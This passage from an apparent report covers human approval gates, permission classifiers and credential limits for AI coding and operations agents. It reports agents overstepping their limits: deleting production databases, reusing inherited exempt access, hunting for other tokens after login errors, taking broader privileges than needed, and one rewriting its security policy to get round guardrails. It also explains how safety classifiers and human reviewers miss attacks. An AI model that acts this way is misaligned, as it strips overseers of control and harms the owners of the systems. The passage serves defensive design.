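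The facts must also belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves a change to that version too, but then revokes the second approval. If the harness checks separately for a live approval and for any past approval of version 8, both checks pass even though the only live approval is for version 7.

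When one service stores approvals and another makes the change, it is hard to check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. The approval service can instead issue a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permit for that exact change. A reservation can stay valid after a person revokes the approval, so its lifetime sets roughly how long they may be unable to stop the call.

### The timing condition

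Once a call has left the gate, or if there was no gate, the person is in a race:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to arrive < time to the point of no return

All times are measured from the moment the call leaves the harness. If the engineer in the earlier example spends two of the five minutes noticing the alert and three deciding, and the stop then takes five seconds to reach the hosting service, the left side is 305 seconds.

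| How the service deletes the snapshots | Time to the point of no return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2 seconds | The stop arrives about five minutes late |
| From a queue, after ten minutes | 600 seconds | The stop arrives with 295 seconds to spare |
| After hiding them for 72 hours | 259,200 seconds | The engineer has nearly three days to spare |

The time to notice is the least reliable number here. If the engineer is at lunch and notices after 40 minutes, the queue gives no protection. If the agent deletes the snapshots at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 72-hour delay is long enough for an engineer who sees the alert 63 hours later, at 9 a.m. on Monday, but too short if Monday is a public holiday and nobody sees the alert until 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

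An action with many parts becomes irreversible one part at a time. If the mail service sends one email per second, about 305 of the 400 emails have gone out when the engineer's stop arrives, and the other 95 customers don't receive the confusing message.

The condition that a person must have enough time to respond comes from industrial safety. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) estimate how long a chemical plant takes to get from an alarm to a dangerous state by dividing the difference between the alarm reading and the dangerous reading by the rate of change. The operator's whole response has to fit within that time. They cite an industry guideline that allows operators at least 20 to 30 minutes for safety alarms. In the plant unit they modelled, the available times were well below this, so they conclude that the alarms didn't count as effective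 protection. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the British safety regulator, HSE, similarly advises plants to set alarm levels so that operators have time to carry out a defined response before the situation escalates.

A yes-or-no question about a database is simpler than a fault in a distillation column, so the 20-minute figure may not apply here. But an alert still shouldn't count as a safeguard if a person needs more time to respond than the window allows. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 54 of the 60 cases in which nobody had a real chance to intervene involved highly autonomous systems. At one financial firm, someone used a routine-sounding request to get an agent to export 45,000 customer records. No one had to approve the export, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left.

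### What silence should mean

Every gate needs a rule for when nobody answers. It can refuse, wait, escalate or proceed.

Refusing is the right default for an action that can't be undone. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security layer for agents, queues doubtful calls and pauses the agent. If the user rejects the call or a time limit runs out, it blocks the call and logs the event. UT Austin's lecture likewise teaches students never to treat an operator's unavailability as implied permission. But refusing can also do harm. If an agent takes a shop's website offline for maintenance, the gate holds the call to restore it, and nobody answers, the site stays offline. It would be better to ask about both calls before the first one runs.

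Waiting makes sense when delay does almost no harm, as with deleting old snapshots to save on storage. An open-ended wait is a problem if other work depends on the answer. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, lists workflows that stall indefinitely among common mistakes. After a long wait, the harness should also prepare the request again, because the person would otherwise see outdated information about the system.

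If an action is both urgent and dangerous, the gate should escalate to someone else. That person needs the authority and background to decide well, and can be hard to find overnight. The escalation chain also needs a final step. AWS suggests escalating to a second reviewer, then to management or a safe fallback, which is typically to block the operation.

Proceeding is defensible only if delay would do more harm than a wrong action and the action is limited and easy to reverse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual framework for automated security work, gives the example of an automatically expiring block on a suspicious network source. It compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there isn't enough time to approve actions individually, the organisation must either authorise a bounded set of them in advance or not automate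 them. Advance authorisation doesn't contradict the lecture, because the permission comes from whoever authorised the set. A message such as "this will run in ten minutes unless you object" instead treats silence as consent, so it has to leave enough time for review even at hours when people are asleep.

### Gateways and paused workflows

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers. An agent performs low-risk, reversible actions on its own and medium-risk actions with the operator's knowledge, but it needs explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. The organisation writes the tiers as rules in Cedar, a policy language. A gateway between the agent and its tools applies the rules before anything runs, so unlike Lemkin's freeze, they still apply if the model ignores them.

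The two AWS pages differ slightly on small changes. The page on tiers lets an agent make low-risk, reversible changes alone, while the other requires one reviewer for low-risk writes. An organisation that follows AWS therefore has to choose between them, and its choice will probably determine how many approval prompts its staff see. AWS rules out letting a language model make the final decision about a request's risk level if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because that material could lead the model to label a dangerous request as low-risk.

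For the hold itself, AWS describes a workflow that pauses and waits for a token. It has four stages:

1. The workflow reaches the risky step, issues a token that identifies this particular pause, and stops.
2. An approval application receives the token and shows the request to a reviewer.
3. The reviewer decides, and the application returns the token with a success or failure message.
4. The workflow continues, or takes a separate path if the answer is no or the time runs out.

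The reviewer never handles the token or the credentials behind it. The token only identifies the workflow that may continue, so the builder must still make sure the next step uses the arguments the reviewer saw. AWS also recommends saving the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences before notifying the reviewer. It recommends showing this information in the same place as the buttons.

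Waiting inside the agent's own process is more fragile. On AWS's hosting service for agents, badly written waiting code can block the regular health check, and the service then ends the session after 15 minutes.

### Dry runs and staged changes

A reviewer can judge an effect much more easily than a command. UT Austin's lecture gives the command for the Replit deletion as `npm run db:push`, and a reviewer couldn't tell from that alone that 1,206 records were about to be deleted. A dry run works out what a command would do and reports it without making the change, for instance "this will delete two tables containing 2,400 rows".

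A dry run is a prediction, and the real run may differ if the data has changed. A staged change avoids part of this problem, because the agent prepares the new version somewhere harmless and the gate later puts that same version into effect. Programmers work this way with pull requests. The agent proposes new code, the reviewer reads a diff (a list of the lines added and removed), and the code joins the main version only after approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues use pull requests as their main example and have the gate compare digests of the approved version and the version about to go live. If the reviewer edits the text first, the record keeps digests of the old version, the edit and the result.

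Staging also works outside programming. A consultant told IT Brew about a cleaning company whose agent might overwrite good job records with bad ones. The consultant added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary area and notifies an employee, who can undo mistakes. Emails can wait in a drafts folder. A password reset is harder to stage because the change is useful only once it is live.

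A diff doesn't show every effect of a change. A one-line edit to a settings file may restart a service that thousands of people are using, so the reviewer also needs to know what the change will cause.

### Approving a plan or each call

Requiring approval for each tool call gives a person the most control but also causes the most interruptions. Wang and colleagues note that one request to reorganise a login module can trigger dozens of prompts. This is a poor way to design a reviewer's job, though how well people review under these conditions needs to be measured.

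Approving a whole plan replaces those prompts with one and can give the reviewer more context. A reviewer who sees only "delete the old snapshots" may think the agent is tidying up, but would react differently if the previous step were "delete the database". However, an agent chooses its steps as it goes and may depart from the plan. The engineer in the login example would have approved a plan to check the log, correct the password and test the login, but that approval would not have stopped the agent from deleting the database when the login still failed.

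So approving a plan constrains the agent only if software compares each call with the plan and holds any call outside it. If the plan is just text in the conversation, the agent can ignore it, as happened with Lemkin's freeze. Bindschaedler and colleagues represent the plan as a diagram of permitted steps. A validator checks that every path to an irreversible action passes through a human approval, and the runtime, never the model, supplies the record of the path taken. The validator made no errors on 999 artificial plans, some with deliberate faults such as a missing approval step. The test covered only the checking algorithm, not whether an agent could get around it.

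A sensible compromise is for a person to approve the reversible part of a plan all at once and each irreversible call separately. In the login task, one approval would cover reading logs and editing settings that have saved copies, and the agent would ask again before each call that deletes data or contacts customers.

Standing approvals also cover future calls. AWS accepts them for routine operations if each is limited to a specific command, form of arguments or resource, and can be revoked. It advises against approving every future operation of a given type. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a cautious kind of reuse on old records, applying an earlier decision only when the new case matched the earlier one exactly on chosen features. This would have avoided only 0.9% of code reviews. It would have avoided 72% of decisions on writing suggestions, but in about 38% of those the person had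 decided differently. The person wasn't necessarily right each time, but an earlier approval is weak evidence of what someone would decide now, even when the two requests match on every feature a program compares.

### Every route to the same effect

An agent can usually do the same thing in several ways. It could delete a database with a dedicated tool, a terminal command, a direct call to the hosting company's programming interface, or a script run by a scheduled job. Requiring approval for the dedicated tool covers only the first of these. An agent may try the others after a refusal without being malicious, because it is still trying to complete its task. PocketOS lost its database through one of these other routes, a programming interface call that deleted it immediately.

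Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore give the credential for the irreversible action only to the gate. The agent can attempt any call, but the service will carry out that action only for the gate. They acknowledge that common coding agents don't work like this. Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could bypass the gate. Before agents, the person who approved a code change usually also held the credential used to carry it out. With an agent, approval and execution are separate, and somebody has to deliberately link them again.

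An agent can also skip an approval step when it inherits the access of a person who is exempt from that step. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, an engineer at AWS assigned a bug to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, in December 2025. Kiro took on the engineer's elevated access, which was exempt from the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours.

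Starting from the effect is therefore better than starting from the tool. For each effect that needs approval, the organisation lists every credential that can be used to cause it, then removes those credentials from the agent's reach or makes the service itself require approval. The list should include the right to edit the gate's rules. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* always reserves such changes for people, since an agent that can rewrite the policy file can open all the other routes with one ordinary file edit.

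## Whether people catch a dangerous action when asked

An approval gate is only useful if the person behind it sometimes refuses a call. The steps in the previous section ensure that the call a person approves is the call that runs, but not that the person refuses a bad one. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether people refuse bad calls, and most people failed it.

### A test with 1,053 people

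Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers whom a research vendor paid to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

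The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, the automatic reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also counted the disagreements. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

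| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting either auto mode or the testers block a command would have caught 943 of the dangerous commands, raising detection from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%. The gain is small because the testers caught only 5.2% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 14.6% of those it caught.

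The experiment tested only routine-looking requests in a stream of routine requests, so it doesn't show that human approval is worthless. It also doesn't show how people would respond to a prompt that appears twice a week, names the production database and warns that no backup exists. Making prompts rare is probably not enough by itself, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. A large improvement would have to come from a better explanation, or from the reviewer having something to lose.

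The testers had nothing to lose because the project wasn't theirs, and it's harder to tell a strange command from a normal one in an unfamiliar environment. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly due to which testers got that far, because a tester who approves everything instantly will see more prompts than one who reads them.

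Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since it says that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. The comparison also favors strict reviewers, because every test command was dangerous and software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% therefore means little without the rate of false alarms, which Anthropic measured separately.

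### What people do with real prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is only weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They often do so just because they want a different design, but the rejections show that the same people will read and push back when the question is worth their time.

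Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some terminal commands in advance. Many of these rules let any Python script run, which in practice allows almost anything.

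Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was about as harmful as deleting production data, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

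I would be wrong to read this as auto mode preventing more than half of the harm.

 

Users choose their own mode, and someone working on a live database has more reason to keep manual prompts than someone building a toy app. The manual sessions may therefore have had access to more production data. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

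### How auto mode decides

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Auto mode replaces most of those questions with a fixed sequence, which Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, sets out:

1. The user's own rules apply first. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule produces a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the call through. Auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to run any code.
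2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead, with a few protected exceptions.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block the call.
4. If the classifier blocks it, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to argue for its own action. It also doesn't see the results of earlier calls, because an attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. This partly addresses AWS's objection to letting a model make the final decision when that model reads the same untrusted material as the agent.

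By default the classifier blocks production deployments and database migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage, granting access rights, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. A user can clear many of these blocks in conversation, but must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" isn't enough to let the agent overwrite a shared code history, because the user must also name the branch.

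Claude Code always prompts a person when an ask rule applies. It also goes back to prompting after auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and auto mode stays paused until the user approves an action. If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code refuses the call. An unattended run usually has nobody to prompt, so the blocked call doesn't run and the agent continues with other work.

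A user can also type something like "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will block deployments until the user lifts the restriction. This is stronger than Lemkin's code freeze, because a second model checks each call against the instruction. But the classifier rereads the conversation every time to find the instruction, so it can disappear when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

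### What automatic reviewers miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a less favourable figure than 89%. The company collected 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

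The same page also gives false-alarm rates. The classifier works in two stages, a fast filter that leans towards blocking and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The slower check makes auto mode bearable to use, but it also lets through some dangerous calls that the filter had flagged. These figures predate changes Anthropic made after Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. With the changes, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

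A classifier that reads commands also can't detect harm inside a script or program that a command starts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. It does this in one project folder, but in another, where someone has changed the instructions behind "clean", the same command also deletes the source code.

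The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a safe task that used the same request and command. They ran auto mode on these with another company's model as the classifier, so the result reflects the design more than Anthropic's own model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. That fell to 6.9% when they swapped in their own reviewer, Caper, which first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gives the same model a short report of what changed.

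The results for the safe twins show that a reviewer can't make up for missing this information by being stricter. In a test outside Claude Code, the researchers' reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without the report of effects and 1.0% with it. The researchers deliberately hid the harm, so the 62.7% isn't a rate for everyday work. Caper's sealed copy has no network connection, so Caper can detect an attempt to contact an outside service but can't preview what the service would have done.

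OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 scenarios in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack the agent, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from differences between the models. Without a reviewer, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded, while auto mode had very few to stop. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

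Although Anthropic criticizes manual prompts, it still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It calls auto mode a substitute for running without checks, and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request. This is consistent with the tester study, which measured how people typically respond to prompts, not what a careful reader can do.

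### An experiment in which people refused more often

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much better result from people with no software background. Each of the 113 participants supervised the same simulated day of email, travel and errands, in which an agent proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond those goals, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

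Yan compared three designs. One group decided on every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

People who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching requests (40.3%). They refused about 60%, against 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

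- Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient, the data or the amount of money. Anybody can judge "buy a $25 lounge pass", but a terminal command takes expertise and some effort.
- Seven of the 18 requests were overreaching, so participants had frequent reasons to refuse. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many harmless ones.
- The day ended after 18 prompts, well before the point at which Anthropic's testers were at their worst.
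- The two studies count different things as a mistake. An airport lounge pass is outside the task but hardly dangerous, and some participants may have refused it simply because they didn't want one.

The last difference also makes the 40.3% hard to interpret as a failure rate. Participants approved 88% of requests to call the airport and confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, but only 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling. The 40.3% and the professional testers' rate therefore don't measure the same ability, and comparing them doesn't show that ordinary people are four times as vigilant. Yan's result does show that people can refuse most unwanted actions when they understand what the actions are.

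The standing rules made things worse, and the group that used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on everything. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that came back to them. The strictest participants had chosen "never" for some categories and so saw fewer prompts, which pushes that approval rate up. But this can't fully explain the high rate, because 60% of all the overreaching actions in the group still went ahead. Yan had also added 19 people directly to this group after the random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger without them.

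The group with a model filtering its prompts saw ten prompts instead of 18 but still approved 46.1% of the overreaching requests, so this modest cut brought no visible gain in scrutiny. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between groups, so an organisation can't find out whether its approval process works by asking approvers how they feel about it.

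### How attention runs out

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when a reviewer tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C*, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%:

reliability after *n* requests = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, reliability is 60% at 45 requests and falls to its floor at 65. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions that a model had scored for risk. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64% reduced that to 42%, even though the guard then let some dangerous actions through without review. Sending fewer than that raised the share again.

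An attacker can exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among harmless requests. In the model, a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions lets the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests, while a guard that escalates 26% still catches it.

All of this follows from the assumed curve, which Turan didn't fit to any real reviewers. Its direction matches Anthropic's data, but it starts far too high, since Turan's fresh reviewer catches every dangerous command and a fresh tester in Anthropic's data caught about 17%. If people start at 17%, sending them fewer requests can't make the gate reliable. The harness would have to refuse more calls outright, make more of them reversible, or give the reviewer something better to read.

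Two surveys from late 2026 suggest that developers know they don't read approval prompts closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Careful code review evidently doesn't carry over to approval prompts, and it can't catch an action that leaves no trace in the code, such as deleting a database.

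Knowing about the risks didn't help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many stories they hear and how many prompts they approve. However, developers who inspect diffs were less often careless in approving destructive commands, production changes and access to sensitive data.

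Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." But 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that's true, people sensibly save their attention for riskier requests, and a gate could help by making those requests stand out.

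Neither survey's sample represents developers in general, and both surveys rely on self-reports. People who think they are careful may be wrong, so Anthropic's experiment, which recorded what people did, is better evidence of how careful they are.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files. ("YOLO mode" is the popular name for running an agent without approval prompts.) Inadequate user review was a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned prompts off or otherwise approved actions automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever that file contains. Among incidents and demonstrated attacks where the outcome was known, 40% involved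 losses that nobody could fully recover.

People tend to post about disasters, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often agents damage files. They are more useful as a list of ways approval fails. Turning prompts off was a factor far more often than misreading one, which suggests that too many prompts can lead people to disable approval altogether.

Zhong and colleagues propose replacing most prompts with staging. The agent works on a private version of the files, and the user reviews the accumulated changes in one diff at the end instead of guessing about dozens of commands along the way. Developers already know how to check diffs. The system still asks before the agent reads something sensitive, because a read can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer decisions from the user and matched the usual success rate.

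### Fewer prompts or compulsory approval

Some argue that people are poor reviewers, so software should make nearly all the decisions without asking them. Others argue that a person must approve any action with serious consequences. AWS recommends this approval for high-risk actions, and some official guidance requires it.

The case for fewer prompts is strong for routine commands. Prompts interrupt the work, people miss most of the dangerous actions they are asked to approve, and some users get annoyed enough to turn prompts off entirely. The case for compulsory approval is that some mistakes are too serious to leave to a classifier that let through 17% of its own company's real cases. A person may also know things that aren't in the transcript, such as that the finance team is closing its accounts tonight. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to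 check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

These positions mostly concern different actions. An organisation can let a classifier handle the hundreds of ordinary commands and write ask rules for the handful that could destroy a live database. Auto mode already supports this, because ask rules still produce a prompt. Removing the ordinary prompts might also help people judge the remaining ones, though the results from Yan's filtered group are a reason not to count on it.

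The effect of adding a person to a classifier depends on what happens when they disagree. If either can block a call, adding a person can only increase detection. If the person can overrule the classifier, the result may be much worse. In Anthropic's study, testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, so they would have let 85% of those through if they had the final say. Auto mode partly works this way, since it falls back to manual prompts after repeated blocks. A tired user then has to decide just when the agent is trying something suspicious. Someone has to be able to overrule a false alarm, but for an irreversible action it would be safer if that were a second person, or if the prompt showed the reason for the block.

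The benefit of compulsory approval therefore depends on how well the approver reviews. Anthropic's testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If a careful reviewer with a good prompt caught 60% of them, roughly the refusal rate in Yan's study, total detection would rise from 89.0% to 95.6%. The 95.6% figure is only an illustration, because commands that fool a classifier may be harder for people to catch too. But there is reason to expect a project's owner to catch more than a hired tester, because the classifier's most common known error is misjudging whether the user consented, and the owner can tell that without any expertise in commands.

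Compulsory approval also needs to be limited to a short list of actions. In the replay of recorded runs described earlier, a rule that held only high-severity calls for approval still produced nearly one prompt per harmless run. Those runs were mostly customer-service tasks, where changing a booking counts as serious. An organisation that defines "high-impact" that broadly will still get the frequent prompts it was trying to avoid.

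### What a prompt should show

The person at the gate needs to know what the call will do, what it will do it to, and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose the agent in the login example asks to delete the old snapshots by running a script:

| | A typical prompt | A prompt that someone can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Run `./cleanup.sh` | Deletes 14 snapshots, including every copy from before March |
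| Target | `db-login-02` | The login test database, which the billing team also uses |
| Recoverability | Nothing | Permanent after 72 hours; no other copy exists |

The action's effect matters most, and the harness should work it out from a dry run or a staged change. The agent's own summary isn't good enough, for the same reason that auto mode's classifier never sees it. Caper's results suggest that a report of effects is more useful than extra background. The automatic reviewer did very well when given only the command and the report. Giving it the whole conversation without a report reduced harm but made it block more safe commands.

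The target should be identified by a name the reader recognises and clearly marked if it is a live system. This guards against an honest mistake Anthropic describes, in which the agent thinks a shared resource is a test copy.

Prompts omit recoverability more often than any other item. Salerno and colleagues recommend stating whether a rollback exists and how it works, and warning more strongly when there is none. The harness should confirm this with the service that holds the backup. If nobody has checked, the prompt should show "unknown" rather than a reassuring guess, which would be worse than leaving the answer blank.

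Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when they had to make all 18, so a prompt should state any permanent loss in its first line and can show the full command below. Such prompts would plausibly help people catch more dangerous actions, given how Yan's participants did with plain descriptions, but the direct evidence comes from automatic reviewers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues list the idea as a hypothesis for future studies. Until someone tests it on people, an organisation shouldn't treat a well-written prompt as a reason to do without a backup.

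## Changing credentials without locking people out

A saved copy of a database is only useful to someone who can still sign in and restore it. Credentials create two risks. An agent may hold a credential that grants more access than its task needs, so a mistake can do more damage. An agent may also change credentials so that people lose their own access, including the ability to revoke the agent's access. The password reset in the login example involved both risks.

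### The billing-role case

Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role that grants full administrative control at the root of the account. Auto mode blocked the call because the role went far beyond the request.

A full administrator can read bills, so the role would have worked and a test of whether the task had succeeded would have passed. The excess rights could have stayed in place for months. Anthropic gives few details, but the case shows why a classifier shouldn't be the only defence. If the agent's own credential had allowed it to assign only billing roles, the wider grant would have failed whatever the classifier decided.

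Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents use more power than they need. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offered three tools with narrow rights and three with broad rights, any of which could do the job. Six of the 11 models used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

The researchers also made narrow tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in five scenarios, switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. Switching after two failures is defensible, but the benchmark counts it as a fault because a third narrow tool was still untried, and a connection error doesn't mean the agent needs broader permissions. Anthropic has seen similar behavior in real work, when an agent hit a login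 error and began searching settings files for other access tokens.

The tokens an agent finds are also often too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more rights than they needed. An agent that uses an organisation's existing credentials will probably start with too much access.

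### Narrow, short-lived and separate credentials

A credential's scope is the set of things its holder can do with it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels at which an organisation can narrow an agent's access. For an agent that answers questions about bills, they might work like this:

- The agent sees a tool for reading invoices and none for assigning roles.
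- It can call the tool only when the current step requires it.
- The tool accepts only this customer's account number.
- The result leaves out card numbers.
- A second agent that helps with part of the task gets only the access that part needs.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. If an agent writes a 15-minute token into a log, whoever finds it next week can't use it. But a short lifetime does little to limit the agent itself, which can delete a database in seconds.

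The agent shouldn't decide how much access it gets. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that older security designs relied on a program to narrow its own rights before passing them on. It argues that a language model has not been shown to do this reliably, so a separate credential service should set the scope of the agent's access.

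That service can also keep the secret away from the model. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a design in which the agent names the service it wants to reach, and trusted software attaches the key to the request. This would prevent leaks like the one that occurred when one of Anthropic's agents uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, but the agent could still misuse whatever access the connection gives it.

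An agent can act with a user's authority or with an identity of its own. An agent using a user's authority can't exceed that user's rights, but this offers little protection if the user is an administrator. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended in August 2026 that each agent have a distinct identity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also advised organisations to include API keys, SSH keys (used to log in to servers) and sessions that are already signed in when they work out how much damage an agent could do. Revoking an agent's access is one way to halt it, and if the agent has its own identity, an administrator can do this without locking out the person it works for.

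### Why an agent must not change its own access

All these limits fail if the agent can edit them, so the Australian Signals Directorate recommends preventing agents from modifying their own privileges and from passing rights to other agents without approval. It also calls for expiry times and a record of who granted what.

The rule should also cover the access of anyone who supervises the agent. An agent can escape control without gaining wider rights if the person who could revoke its current ones can't sign in. It may lock that person out by accident, for instance by closing accounts that look unused or enforcing a stricter login policy.

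An agent could also gain wider rights indirectly, by creating a second account with a higher role and using that account's key, or by joining a group whose members have those rights. SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive told a conference about an agent that rewrote the security policy it had been given to get around its guardrails. He sells protection against such agents and the company in the story is unnamed, so the story illustrates the risk but is weak evidence of how often it happens.

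In a workable version of the rule, the agent drafts an access change and a person applies it with a credential the agent never holds. The identity system can enforce part of this. Microsoft Entra, which controls who can sign in to an organisation's Microsoft services and what they can do there, has a separate type of identity for agents. Nobody can assign this type of identity the Global Administrator role, which controls everything, or the roles that manage other people's accounts and privileges. Even an administrator can't grant it certain sweeping permissions. Compass Security (2026) examined Entra independently and also found that it blocks the Global Administrator role for agents.

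These blocks still let agents hold powerful roles. Microsoft describes the permitted roles as lower privileged, but they include Exchange Administrator, which manages the organisation's email, and Microsoft 365 Backup Administrator. An agent with the Exchange role could interfere with the alerts people receive about it. An organisation therefore needs its own list of roles that no agent may hold.

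### Replacing a key step by step

Google Cloud and Cristian Ilac of AWS both describe key rotation, the replacement of an old key with a new one, as having a period when both keys work. The table adds a human login to their steps because an agent could complete a rotation that keeps all programs working but locks everyone out.

| Step | What can go wrong | The way back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the new key | Nobody saves the secret, which AWS shows only once | Create another key |
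| 2. Keep the old key valid | Someone switches it off too early | Switch it on again |
| 3. Move programs and people to the new key | A forgotten program still uses the old key | Nothing has broken yet, so update the program |
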